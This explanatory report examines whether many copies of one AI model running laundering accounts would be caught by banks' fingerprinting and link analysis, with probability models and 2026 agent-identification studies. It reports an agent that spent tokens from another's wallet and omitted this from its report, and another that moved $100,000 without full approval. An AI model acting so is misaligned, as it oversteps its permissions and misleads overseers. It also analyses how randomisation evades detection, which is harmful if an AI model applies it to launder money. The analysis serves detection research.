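# Do copies of one AI model give themselves away to financial crime controls?

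## The argument and the background it needs

Money laundering means disguising where criminal income came from so that its owner can spend it. Nearly every country requires banks to check the identity of new customers, monitor payments, report suspicious ones to the authorities and hand over records when an investigation follows. These anti-money-laundering (AML) controls miss a great deal of laundering. Östman, Callisen and colleagues (2025), in *AMLGENTEX*, call the worldwide effort "largely ineffective" and attribute this to deliberate evasion, the rarity of confirmed cases and how little of the payment network any one bank can see. Leakage is the share of criminal money or accounts that gets past the controls.

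An AI agent is a language model inside a harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it instructions and tools for tasks such as filling in forms and making payments. One model can run in thousands of separate sessions at once, and each session is an instance, or copy, of the model. People who worry about agents with access to money often argue that if the controls miss most human launderers, they will miss AI agents too. The counterargument is that human launderers are mostly unrelated people with different habits, whereas the instances of one model are in some sense the same launderer many times over, so a bank that recognised the likeness might catch them all together.

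### How laundering works, and what each control sees

Östman and colleagues follow the usual division of laundering into placement, layering and integration. Suppose an operator (a person, an organisation or conceivably an AI system) controls 200 accounts, 25 at each of eight banks, and wants to launder the takings of an online fraud. These are money mule accounts, which are used to receive criminal money and pass it on for somebody else. Fraudsters routinely use such networks. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets the global AML standard. Its 2026 paper *Cyber-Enabled Fraud* describes a growing number of schemes that include laundering from the start, through nominee accounts, mule networks and a trade in bank accounts.

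Placement is the entry of the money into the financial system. In the example, the victims do most of it themselves by sending transfers to some of the 200 accounts. Cash crime is harder to detect because a bank doesn't know about the cash until someone deposits it. If the launderer simply spends it, the only trace may be a bank balance that goes unusually untouched. In layering, the next stage, the accounts pass money to each other and to outsiders until the trail back to the fraud is long and hard to follow. In integration, the money reappears as ordinary-looking purchases or business income. Account holders or a crew of handlers do all this in the human version of the scheme, and instances of a model do it in the AI version.

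Identity checks come first, and they cover one applicant at a time. Across the eight banks, staff or software look at 200 names and 200 sets of documents to check that each person exists and is who they claim to be. Forgery can defeat these checks. FATF's *Horizon Scan*, a paper on AI and deepfakes, describes criminals in one country who merged details of victims and suspects into "hybrid" identities and used them to open bank accounts. A basic identity check also does not test whether applicant 40 resembles applicant 12, which is what matters here.

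Transaction monitoring then runs for as long as the account stays open. It relies mostly on fixed rules that raise an alert when a payment or an account crosses a threshold. In *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026) observe that most of these alerts are false alarms. A deeper problem, they note, is that many laundering patterns appear only across accounts. If money fans out from one account to twenty and then gathers in another, each transfer may look normal on its own. The pattern alone doesn't prove laundering either. Östman and colleagues list fan-out among the normal patterns as well as the suspicious ones, and an employer's monthly payroll is an ordinary example.

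Each bank also sees only its own part of the network, and banks share little data. The 200 accounts form 19,900 pairs. With 25 accounts at each of eight banks, only 2,400 of those pairs, about one in eight, are inside a single bank. For the rest, no bank holds both accounts and can compare them using its own data.

When an analyst cannot find an innocent explanation for an alert, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the country's financial intelligence unit, the agency that collects these reports. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, gives the American threshold as $5,000 and lists a separate routine report for cash transactions above $10,000. Suspicious activity reports record suspicions, often unverified, and are a poor guide to who is guilty. In the example, one bank might report three of its 25 accounts and another bank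 two. The intelligence unit is then the first place where those five accounts could be seen together.

Investigators see more than anyone else, but they see it late and in few cases. FATF describes a case in which an intelligence unit combined reports from banks, cryptocurrency firms and members of the public, and uncovered a securities fraud that relied on deepfaked news broadcasts. The investigators traced the money into a central account and then into cryptocurrency wallets. They learned that the software came from a foreign supplier and that the internet infrastructure was in another country. They still had trouble establishing who ultimately owned the wallets, because the perpetrators had registered them with synthetic identities.

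### The argument in steps

The inference from leaky controls to AI evasion goes like this:

1. AML controls fail to stop most criminal money.
2. An AI agent can do the work of a human launderer, or soon will be able to: hold accounts, get through identity checks, move money.
3. So an AI agent, or a criminal with many of them, would get most of the money through as well.

Someone who makes the counterargument can grant the first two steps and still deny the conclusion:

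4. Instances of one model act alike, and instances under one operator tend to share equipment.
5. The likeness leaves fingerprints across accounts. A behavioural fingerprint is a repeatable pattern in what an agent does, or when. An infrastructural fingerprint is a technical trace that accounts have in common, such as a device, a network address, a payment method or a software configuration.
6. Banks can search for these. Graph analytics treat accounts as points and payments or shared traces as links, and look for suspicious structures. Link analysis starts from one confirmed bad account and works outward to others with ties to it.
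7. Leakage measured on human launderers therefore overstates what AI agents would get away with.

If step 6 holds, the gain could be large. A bank that catches one of the operator's 25 accounts there might be able to find the other 24, whereas catching a lone launderer does almost nothing to help it find the next one.

There are two main replies. The first is randomisation, in which an operator who knows about fingerprints varies the timing, choices, wording, model or harness so that the instances look less alike. This is an objection to steps 4 and 5. The second reply accepts that the instances look alike but holds that this doesn't help much. As ordinary customers hand their banking to agents, honest accounts will come to carry the same fingerprints, and a bank that searches for likeness will mostly find honest accounts.

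Some facts already support the second reply. Jones Walker's *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026), a law firm's digest that relies on reporting by American Banker, reports 2.5 million American downloads of Meta's Muse agent between 8 and 19 September 2026. Banks including JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo block the outside agents their customers use. Many agents get through anyway, because they often run in browsers that carry no identifying information, and some imitate the way people type and click.

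Step 7 also has a weakness that doesn't depend on either reply. One crew may run many of the accounts in a human mule network from a few devices, and any existing estimates of leakage presumably cover such networks. So shared equipment makes AI agents easier to catch than human crews only if the agents share more of it. The newer part of the claim is about behaviour, since 200 instances of a model may have something closer to one set of habits, while 200 human account holders each have their own.

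### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A bank could ask whether a session in the example is automated, which model is running it, and whether the accounts have one operator. These questions are easy to confuse because a good detector might answer any of them from the same records, but the bank can find a laundering network only by answering the last one.

If the bank could tell perfectly whether software was running a session, it would flag its 25 bad accounts along with every customer who lets an assistant pay bills. Identifying the model too would narrow the group to users of that model, but for a popular model that may still be an enormous number of people, nearly all of them innocent. It would also miss part of the network if the operator ran some of the accounts on a different model.

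The bank needs evidence that the same operator controls two accounts. A shared device is decent evidence because strangers seldom use the same one, but they often use the same model, so a shared model is weak evidence. The likelihood ratio measures this strength as how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if two accounts share an operator than if they do not. Weak clues can add up. If two accounts opened in the same week and use the same model in the same unusual harness, with apparently the same instructions, that combination might be rare enough among strangers to be useful evidence. The counterargument depends on how rare it is, which has to be measured.

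Some proposals for governing agents already treat the operator and the model separately. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes a scheme called Know Your Agent, with five checks: identity, capability, authority, provenance and recourse. The identity check covers the operator and the legal person ultimately behind the agent, while the capability check covers the model. Mao and colleagues make a similar division from a legal perspective. Under their scheme, whoever deploys an agent must prove who they are, the platform that hosts it does the monitoring, and the instance itself is a process with no regulatory standing. Neither scheme would expose a launderer who registers with false information. Registration might still help indirectly by letting honest agents identify themselves, which would leave dishonest ones fewer unidentified agents to hide among.

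### Who has made the argument

Several authors state the worry, or something close to it. When FATF (2025) announced its horizon scan that October, it warned that criminals could exploit AI agents. The scan lists "fully automated laundering pipelines" run by agents as a potential high-impact risk, under "known-unknowns". In one of its scenarios, agents recruit and manage mules and move millions of dollars a month through hundreds of the mules' accounts, using gambling and gaming platforms. Swain co-chairs FATF's working group on money laundering risks but was writing in a personal capacity in *Global governance gap*, a newspaper column of February 2026. The column goes further, suggesting that agents could operate millions of mule accounts "without creating patterns". It offers no evidence for this claim, and the counterargument is that the agents would create patterns.

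Other work considers AI systems that acquire money of their own. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, discuss both agents used by criminals and agents that pursue aims nobody gave them. Identity rules take effect where cryptocurrency is exchanged for ordinary money, and Marino and Juels worry that agents could learn to get around them. They also mention that tests of whether a model could copy itself and survive unaided already include setting up a Bitcoin wallet. Mao and colleagues add that the law has a gap because AML rules assume a human account holder, and that chains of payments between agents could hide who ultimately owns the money.

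No published work seems to state the counterargument in full, though parts of it appear in the same papers that state the worry. Marino and Juels come closest when they recommend watching for agentic "signatures" on transactions, including with existing fraud-detection systems. But such a signature would show that some agent made a payment without showing whose agent it was. Mao and colleagues provide the premise about similarity, writing that agents built on similar models and trained on overlapping data may behave in correlated ways. They treat this purely as a danger to markets, where agents that each stay within their permissions could still cause a crash by moving together, and they do not consider that the same correlation might help someone trying to catch the agents.

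FATF covers most of step 6. Its warning signs include coordinated activity and the use of one device by different parties, and it suggests using graph analytics to uncover hidden laundering rings. It also gives a real example of link analysis, in which a financial institution grew suspicious of a company's payments and asked for photographs of the premises. The institution's software found that the background closely resembled one in a counterfeit document from an earlier customer, whom the institution had already marked as high risk. The example is good evidence that reused material can link two customers, but it has no bearing on whether copies of a model resemble each other, because a human forger who reuses a background leaves the same trace.

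### Whether it has happened

The public record appears to contain no confirmed case of an AI system laundering money autonomously. FATF says that several of its scenarios draw on real cases but does not identify which. The scenario with hundreds of mule accounts may therefore have happened in some form, but we don't know how much of it humans would have directed.

Some incidents are partly similar. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that in June 2026 an internal OpenAI model needed tokens for a task on a test network, failed to get them by the normal route, and spent some from someone else's wallet. It left the source of the funds out of its final report. The tokens had no monetary value, and OpenAI discovered the episode only in September. Jones Walker relays a case with real money, in which a customer's agent reset the password, changed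 which accounts could approve transfers and moved $100,000 out without the customer's full approval. That is an unauthorised payment, and there is no sign that anyone was disguising criminal income.

The largest of these stories is also the least certain. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* reports a claim by the security firm Straiker that criminals used AI agents against more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America and got into bank accounts with limited human involvement. Nobody has independently verified this across the alleged targets, and Straiker does not allege any laundering. The story bears on step 4 because, if Straiker is right, the criminals used models from three developers in the same campaign, so their agents were not all copies of one model.

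## Theory: when similarity raises the chance of detection

The counterargument depends on step 6, the claim that banks can use similarity between accounts to catch more of them. Simple probability shows when that would happen. The calculations below continue the example of one operator with 200 accounts at eight banks. The inputs are illustrative round numbers, not estimates of what happens in real banks.

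### Similarity on its own

Suppose ordinary monitoring catches each of an operator's n accounts with probability p. The operator then expects to lose pn accounts, or 4 accounts if p is 2% and n is 200.

The expected number of losses is 4 however alike the accounts are, because it is the sum of the 200 separate probabilities. Similarity affects how widely the losses vary around that average. If 200 people with different habits run the accounts and monitoring catches them independently, the operator will usually lose between one and eight. If the accounts are perfect copies, so that whatever exposes one exposes all of them, the operator has a 2% chance of losing all 200 and a 98% chance of losing none. An operator who ran the scheme with perfect copies every month would lose all 200 about once in 50 months, instead of losing about four each month.

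Similarity between copies isn't, by itself, a reason to expect more detection. There is a 2% chance that the bank recognises the shared pattern and catches the whole network, and a 98% chance that it misses the same pattern all 200 times.

### What link analysis adds

Now suppose that once monitoring has caught at least one account, link analysis finds a share r of the rest. The operator can lose an account in two ways. Monitoring may catch it directly, with probability p. Otherwise monitoring misses it (probability 1 − p), catches at least one of the other n − 1 accounts (probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, if catches are independent), and link analysis then leads the bank to it (probability r). Multiplying those three probabilities and adding p gives:

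expected share lost = p + r[(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ]

With p = 2%, n = 200 and r = 70%, the expected share is about 69%, so the operator loses about 139 accounts on average instead of 4. Almost all of the increase comes from link analysis, which nearly always has an account to start from because monitoring has a 98% chance of catching at least one of the 200. For a lone launderer, n is 1, so the bracketed term is zero and the formula gives p again.

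Much of this gain depends on banks cooperating. If each bank can follow links only among its own 25 accounts, it has a 40% chance of catching a first account from which to trace others, and the operator's expected loss across all eight banks falls from 139 accounts to about 57.

The assumption that catches are independent matters even more. Let q be the probability that monitoring catches at least one account. Then, for any pattern of dependence between catches:

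expected share lost = p + r(q − p)

Link analysis can only work when monitoring catches at least one account, which happens with probability q. Monitoring directly catches an average share p of the accounts, which leaves q − p for link analysis to find. When catches are independent, q is 98%. When the accounts are perfect copies, q equals p and the gain disappears, because monitoring catches either all the accounts, leaving none to find, or none of them, leaving no caught account to start from.

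Real copies would fall somewhere in between. A standard model for this is the beta-binomial distribution. Every account in one operation has the same probability of being caught, but that probability varies between operations around an average of 2%. It is higher for operations whose habits happen to trip the monitoring rules. The table shows what happens to the 200 accounts as the correlation between catches rises, with r still at 70%.

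| Correlation between catches | Chance of catching at least one account | Expected loss out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 139 |
| 0.01 | 89% | 126 |
| 0.1 | 44% | 63 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 17 |
| 1 | 2% | 4 |

A correlation of only 0.1 removes more than half of the expected loss. This is a serious problem for the counterargument, because the likeness that makes accounts easier to link (a higher r) also tends to make monitoring miss them all together (a lower q). For a human crew with independent catches and an r of 50% from shared phones, the expected loss is 100 accounts. For AI copies with a correlation of 0.1, it is 63 accounts at an r of 70%, and only 88 even if link analysis is perfect. The copies lose fewer accounts here despite being easier to link, but with other inputs they would lose more than the humans, so greater likeness alone does not determine which group loses more.

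The counterargument looks strongest when the first detection doesn't depend on the copies' habits. For example, a fraud victim may complain to their bank, or police may find an account number on a seized phone. Such events expose accounts more or less at random, so q stays high, and similarity can help the bank find the rest. The counterargument looks weakest when the bank relies on behavioural rules for the first detection, because a habit that gets one copy past a rule will probably get the others past it too.

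The formula also counts accounts, not money. If link analysis finds an account after the money has been sent on, the operator loses the account but keeps the money. Leakage would therefore fall less when measured in money than in accounts, and the difference would depend on how fast the bank works.

### How much a shared model proves

The value of r depends on the evidence that links the accounts. The first kind of evidence is the model that runs them. We assume that a bank can identify the model behind every agent-run account without error, although laboratory tests have measured lower accuracy.

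If a model runs a share s of all agent-run accounts, two unrelated accounts both run that model with probability s². The probability that they match on any model is the sum of s² over all models. For four models with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the sum is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.30. Two accounts under one operator always match if the operator uses a single model, so the likelihood ratio of a match is at most 1/0.30, or 3.3. An operator who splits the accounts evenly between two models lowers the ratio to about 1.7, because only half of the pairs then match.

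The strength of the evidence also depends on which model the accounts share. A match on the model with 40% of the market has a likelihood ratio of 2.5, and a match on the one with 10% has a ratio of 10. A match is therefore the weakest evidence when the operator picks the most popular model.

An analyst also has to consider the base rate, which is the share of all accounts that belong to the operator. Suppose the eight banks can search a million accounts between them, and 50,000 legitimate accounts run the same model as the operator's 200. If an analyst catches one criminal account and searches for every account on the same model, the search returns 50,200 accounts, of which 0.4% are criminal.

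Likelihood ratios give the same answer. Only 5% of the million accounts run this model, so one of the operator's accounts is 20 times more likely to match than a random customer's. But the odds that a random account belongs to the operator are about 1 to 5,000 before a match, so a match raises them to only about 1 to 250. The ratio is 20 rather than 2.5 because the comparison is with all customers, most of whom still do their own banking. It will fall towards 2.5 as more customers bank through agents.

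A shared device is much better evidence. Suppose half of the operator's accounts have used the same device as the account the analyst caught, and only one in 100,000 unrelated accounts has. The likelihood ratio is 50,000. A search for accounts that have used the device finds about 100 of the operator's accounts and about ten innocent ones, so about 91% of the matches belong to the operator.

Several weaker clues combined can have the same effect. If 1% of the 50,000 legitimate accounts also use the operator's harness, 500 innocent accounts match along with the operator's 200, and 29% of the matches are criminal. If one in fifty of those 500 also opened in the same week as the operator's accounts, only ten innocent accounts match both clues, and the criminal share rises to 95%. This assumes that the clues are unrelated among innocent customers, which could easily be false. If the harness had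 just launched and half of its innocent users opened their accounts that week, 250 innocent accounts would match both clues and the criminal share would be 44%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in detecting computer intrusions. Beznosov's (2012) lecture slides, *Intrusion Detection*, reproduce an example from a later version of the paper, in which a computer system logs a million records a day and 20 of them come from intrusions. Even if the detector flags all 20 and wrongly flags only one innocent record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real.

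The operator's 200 accounts are ten times as common as those 20 records, so the bank's task is somewhat easier. If half of the accounts it flags are to be criminal, it can flag at most one innocent account in 5,000. Flagging everyone who uses the operator's model would catch one innocent account in 20.

A bank could put an account on a watch list because of the AI model using it, then act once a rarer clue turns up. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes similar "waiting-time policies" for computer networks, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring every signal makes the detector useless. Hackers are so rare among users that most of those flagged by even a good detector may be innocent. The risk for a bank is that the money leaves while it waits.

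### What randomisation can and cannot hide

An operator who knows this can vary how the copies behave. Whether this avoids detection depends on how much the copies resemble each other and, separately, on how much they differ from ordinary customers.

Suppose ordinary customers leave incoming money in their accounts for two weeks on average, and the copies all send it on after exactly three hours. The identical delay links the accounts to each other, and the short delay makes each one suspicious. If the copies instead choose random delays of up to two days, the delays no longer link the accounts. But the average delay is still only a day, so the accounts still look very different from those of ordinary customers.

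Some of this difference comes from the accounts' purpose, which is to receive money and send it on. If the operator wants to move $2 million a month through 200 accounts, the average account must receive $10,000 a month and send on nearly all of it, however much the dates and amounts vary. The operator can reduce that average by using more accounts or taking more time, both of which are costly, but not by switching some accounts to another model or harness.

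In principle, copies could not be detected from their behaviour if it exactly matched the statistical distribution of ordinary customers' behaviour. Random variation alone doesn't produce that match, and if the copies vary more than real customers do, the extra variation is a sign that they aren't ordinary customers.

The formula also implies that randomisation may increase the operator's losses. Copies that behave differently are less likely to all escape monitoring for the same reason, so q, the chance that monitoring catches at least one of them, goes up. Suppose catches have a correlation of 0.1 across copies, r is 70% and the expected loss is 63 accounts. If randomisation removes the correlation, q rises from 44% to 98%, and the operator loses fewer accounts only if r falls below about 30%. An operator who changes some habits but leaves the accounts on shared devices could therefore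 lose more accounts.

### Adding up weak evidence

Even if randomisation leaves only a faint signal in each account, a bank with millions of records might still hope to add those signals up.

The natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio measures evidence in units called nats, with one nat equal to a ratio of about 2.7. Likelihood ratios from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so their nats add, which makes the evidence easier to combine. The model match, with a ratio of 20, gives 3.0 nats, and the shared device, with a ratio of 50,000, gives 10.8.

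The odds that a random account belongs to the operator start at 1 to 5,000, so the bank needs a likelihood ratio of 5,000 to reach even odds. That is ln(5,000), or about 8.5 nats of evidence for each account. Suppose each action by a copy, such as a login or a payment, provides an average of 0.01 nats of evidence that the account isn't an ordinary customer's. After 50 independent actions the bank has 0.5 nats, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which raises the odds to roughly 1 to 3,000. Reaching even odds would take about 850 actions, and a launderer who can abandon accounts early might need fewer than that from each one.

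The 200 accounts together provide 100 nats of evidence, which would be overwhelming if the bank knew which 200 accounts to add up. Suppose a separate clue sorted the million accounts into 5,000 groups of 200 and put all of the operator's accounts into one group. Picking the right group also takes about 8.5 nats, but the bank can now use the combined 100 nats from the whole group. Without the clue, the bank has to consider every possible set of 200 accounts. The natural logarithm of the number of such sets is about 1,900, so the bank needs about 1,900 nats to single out the right one and has only 100.

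Statisticians study this as the problem of rare and weak signals. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) considers a large number of scores. Nearly all are random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a small fraction have a slightly higher average. One motivating example is covert radio communication, in which the sender uses a few frequencies and may change them at random, so no single frequency looks clearly busy. An operator who randomises does something similar. In this model, an account that supplies 0.5 nats on average has an average score one standard deviation above that of an ordinary account.

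That shift is very hard to detect. Adding up all million scores doesn't help, because the operator's accounts raise the total by 200 while chance moves it by about 1,000 either way. Looking at the highest scores doesn't help either, because the highest among a million innocent accounts will be nearly 5, while the highest among the operator's 200 will usually be below 4.

Donoho and Jin propose a test called higher criticism, named after a remark by the statistician John Tukey. He described a young researcher who was delighted that 11 out of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone should produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many thresholds. It counts the scores above each threshold, subtracts the number expected by chance, and finds the largest excess relative to its normal variation. The test works almost wherever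 the best possible test would, and the user doesn't need to know how many signals there are or how strong they are.

In the example, though, even the best possible test could not detect that a laundering network was there. About 66,800 scores exceed 1.5 by chance, give or take 250, and the operator's accounts add about 48. Donoho and Jin give an exact boundary below which every method fails as the number of scores grows. For 200 accounts in a million, the boundary is ln(5,000/√1,000,000) = ln(5), or about 1.6 nats per account. The example has only 0.5 nats per account.

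Larger and more conspicuous networks should be easier to detect. In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), the same two statisticians simulated sets of a million scores in which 1,000 were shifted up by two standard deviations, or 2 nats each. Over 100 repetitions, higher criticism separated these sets well from pure noise.

Detecting that a network exists is much easier than identifying its accounts. *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) treats these as separate problems, each with its own boundary. The boundary for identifying individual signals is exactly ln(5,000) here, the same 8.5 nats as the simple calculation from the odds. Between 1.6 and 8.5 nats per account, a bank could be confident that its customers included a hidden network but unable to tell who was in it. It couldn't close any accounts on that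 basis, although it might decide to investigate further. Above 8.5 nats it could find most of the network, and finding every account without a mistake would take about 36 nats.

These boundaries are exact only in the limit of infinitely many accounts. They are approximate for a million accounts, but the gap between 0.5 and 8.5 nats is wide enough that the error hardly matters.

### Comparing accounts in pairs

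The analysis so far scores each account separately, but the counterargument is about the resemblance between accounts. The operator's 200 accounts form 19,900 pairs, and evidence from those pairs can be far more powerful. In *Information Limits for Recovering a Hidden Community*, Hajek, Wu and Xu (2015) study a group of K members hidden among n, where each pair within the group supplies an average of D nats of evidence. They show that nearly the whole group can in principle be recovered if (K − 1)D is more than 2 ln(n/K). For 200 accounts in a million, D needs to be only about 0.09 nats, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of less than 1.1 for each pair.

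A shared model has a likelihood ratio of up to 3.3, or 1.2 nats for each pair, which is 14 times what the theorem requires. This doesn't rescue the counterargument, because Hajek and colleagues assume that every pair supplies independent evidence, and matches on a model are far from independent. If account A runs the same model as B, and B the same as C, then A is certain to match C. The 19,900 matches among 200 accounts therefore add no information beyond the fact that each account runs that model. The 50,000 honest accounts on the model match each other just as well and form a much larger group. Payments between particular accounts come closer to meeting the assumption, because a payment from A to B and another from B to C don't imply one from A to C.

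Even when the data contain enough information to identify a group, a computer may not be able to find it in a reasonable time. In one well-studied version of the problem, every pair of accounts inside the group is linked, and so are half of all other pairs. Among a million accounts, a group of about 40 is large enough to identify in principle, but the known fast methods need a group on the order of the square root of the number of accounts, which is 1,000. A network of 200 falls between these sizes, so those methods may miss it. This problem is less serious if links between unrelated accounts are rare, because each account then has only a few links to check.

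A confirmed bad account makes the search much easier, because the bank can compare every other account with it instead of considering every possible set. Each further confirmed account adds another comparison. If a comparison between two of the operator's accounts supplied 0.5 independent nats, a bank with 17 confirmed accounts would have the 8.5 nats it needs to judge each of the others. Hajek and colleagues use a similar process when they take a roughly correct group and let its members "vote" on who else belongs. Getting started is difficult because one confirmed account gives the bank only 0.5 nats on each of the others, which leaves each with a 1 in 3,000 chance of being the operator's.

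## Laboratory tests of identifying a model from its behaviour

Step 5 of the counterargument is that copies of a model leave a recognisable pattern in what they do. In 2026 several research groups tested whether an observer could identify a model or product from such a pattern. They mostly succeeded, provided the observer already had examples from every candidate. The groups had aims other than detecting money laundering. Some were worried that a malicious website could recognise an agent and choose an attack to suit it. Others wanted to identify the software behind a cyberattack, check that an AI provider serves the model it advertises, or help websites control automated visitors.

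### Watching an agent use a website

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, gave 14 models the same 1,050 tasks, which involved answering questions from Wikipedia and finding products on Amazon. All the models used the same harness, which showed them screenshots and turned their decisions into clicks and keystrokes. A script in each page recorded every click, scroll, keystroke and page change to the millisecond. The researchers left out network addresses and other technical data, so the models could be identified only by their behaviour.

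The researchers reduced each session to 41 numbers, such as the average time between clicks, how widely the clicks were spread over the screen, and the share of clicks that landed on links. They then used classifiers to identify which of the 14 models had produced each session. The best classifier was XGBoost, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They trained it on half of the tasks and tested it on a quarter that it had never seen.

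They report the results as F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of the sessions attributed to a model that the model really produced. Recall is the share of the model's sessions that the classifier attributes to it. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model produced 75 sessions, and the classifier attributes 50 sessions to it, 45 of them correctly. Precision is 90% (45 of 50), recall is 60% (45 of 75) and F1 is 72%. A classifier can't get a high F1 by naming a model only in the clearest cases, which lowers recall, or by naming it constantly, which lowers precision.

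The abstract's figure of "up to 96%" is for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on Wikipedia questions. The average over all 14 models was 79% on one set of Wikipedia questions and between 73% and 75% on the other three sets of tasks. Random guessing would score about 7%. GPT-5.4 scored between 68% and 92% depending on the task, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 66% and 75%, and the lowest score for any model was 45%. Better models were not harder to recognise. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the most questions correctly on the set where the researchers checked accuracy, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which got almost everything wrong, was among the easiest to identify.

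Timing was the most useful clue, especially how long a model waited before its first action and how much its pauses varied. The classifier may therefore have been recognising the speed of a server rather than the habits of a model. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by running three models on two serving programs. A classifier trained on one program and tested on the other still scored 83% to 84%, compared with 94% to 97% when trained on both. The researchers didn't vary the servers' chips or location, so part of the timing signal may still come from infrastructure.

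The classifier also needed a fairly large number of events. Its average score was 27% after 10 events, 56% after 50, 72% after 100 and 75% with the whole session. A customer who logs in and makes one transfer might produce only a few dozen events. A bank could combine an account's sessions over several weeks, which should help, but the experiment classified each session separately. Accuracy also fell as the number of candidate models grew, from about 97% with two models to between 74% and 78% with 14, and banks would face more than 14.

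A bank couldn't just buy a classifier trained on other websites. The score fell below 30% when a classifier was trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon, or the reverse. Even moving from one set of Wikipedia questions to another lowered it to 41–50%. Training on both sets of tasks from the same site brought it back to 71–81%. A bank would therefore have to collect examples by running each model on the bank's own web pages. That seems practical, since about a third of the training sessions gave nearly the full accuracy and retraining took about three seconds.

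These error rates further weaken evidence that was already weak. In the earlier example of four models with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, a match had a likelihood ratio of at most 3.3, assuming perfect identification. If the classifier is instead right 75% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three models, two of the operator's accounts get the same label 58% of the time and two unrelated accounts 27% of the time. The likelihood ratio then falls to about 2.1.

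### Products, and the people who use websites themselves

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, tested seven finished products: OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and two open-source agents called Browser Use and Skyvern. Each product made 1,000 visits to a decoy website to book a flight, shop or post in a forum. The researchers also recruited 56 students, who supplied 546 sessions of the same tasks on their own computers. A classifier had to label each session as human or as one of the seven products.

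The classifier achieved an F1 score of 99.9% with 50 measures of typing, scrolling and mouse movement. It scored 82% with only the 418 technical features that a browser reveals, such as screen size, fonts and time zone. One reason for the lower score was that, for most of the products that ran on the researchers' own machines, the browser features described only the machine. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome, for example, looked identical when they ran on the same Mac.

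Some of the differences in behaviour were crude. The agents' mouse pointers jumped to whatever they clicked, while the students' pointers travelled across the screen. Several products pasted whole blocks of text. When products typed, they left only a few milliseconds between keys, far less than any person does. Skyvern sometimes typed an entry, deleted all of it and typed something equivalent.

Many of these habits come from the harness. For example, Skyvern's source code sets a gap of 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, and Browser Use clears each text field before filling it in. Two models in the same harness would presumably share such habits, while one model in two harnesses might not. Lugoloobi and colleagues likewise found that they had learned to recognise the combination of a model and a harness. Step 4 is therefore safest when it refers to copies of the same model in the same harness,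 which is how an operator who wanted to save effort would probably run them.

The near-perfect score also depended on familiar tasks. When Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria trained the classifier on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third, its score from behaviour alone fell to between 63% and 80%. Adding the browser features raised it above 93%, but the agents used the same machines or cloud systems throughout, which probably made those features more useful than they would be for agents run by strangers. In the standard test, the classifier needed about three minutes of behaviour to reach its best score, or one minute with the browser features.

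The researchers compared their classifier with the free bot-blocking service of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. Their classifier detected all seven products, while Cloudflare's service fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. The comparison favoured the classifier, which had been trained on those seven products. Still, the result suggests that a website with ordinary protection may not notice most agents.

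### Making the agent answer questions

An observer who only watches an agent has to wait for it to do something distinctive. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, question the agent instead. Their method replaces the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that many online services use to check that visitors are human, with multiple-choice questions about preferences, where most of the options are reasonable answers.

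Models strongly favour certain answers. When researchers asked for a colour of the rainbow 20 times, GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude-Sonnet-5 each chose blue every time, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash each chose red every time.

To use such answers, the method first estimates how likely each model is to choose each option. If a model chose an option c times in T trials, and the question has J options, the estimate is:

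(c + 1) / (T + J)

Adding 1 gives a probability above zero to any option that a model never chose in the trials. Without it, a single unexpected answer would rule that model out for good.

With 20 trials and seven colours, the estimated probability of "blue" is 21/27, or 78%, for GPT-5.6-Luna and 1/27, or 3.7%, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The first model is therefore 21 times as likely as the second to answer "blue". But GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude-Sonnet-5 both always chose blue, so the service needs another question to distinguish them.

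One question that works asks the model to choose an African animal from a list of six. GPT-5.6-Luna chose the giraffe all 20 times, while Claude-Sonnet-5 chose the elephant 18 times and the giraffe twice. The method adds one to each animal's count, so it estimates the probability of "elephant" as 1/26 (3.8%) for GPT-5.6-Luna and 19/26 (73%) for Claude-Sonnet-5. It treats the answers to different questions as independent and multiplies their probabilities. For an agent that answers "blue" and then "elephant", the product is 3% for GPT-5.6-Luna and 57% for Claude-Sonnet-5, so Claude-Sonnet-5 is the better match. In the full test, the method calculates this product for every candidate model and picks the model with the highest one.

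The questions have to be chosen carefully because different models can give the same answer. When the researchers asked which animal was the most iconic symbol of Africa, all four models they compared chose the lion every time. They generated 275 questions and kept the 30 for which different models had suggested the most varied options. Then they had another language model remove options that hid the differences between models. For example, four models always chose the "meeple" from a list of board-game tokens, but once it was removed, each had a different favourite. Among the seven models used to build the test, this pruning raised a single question's average accuracy from 47% to 67%.

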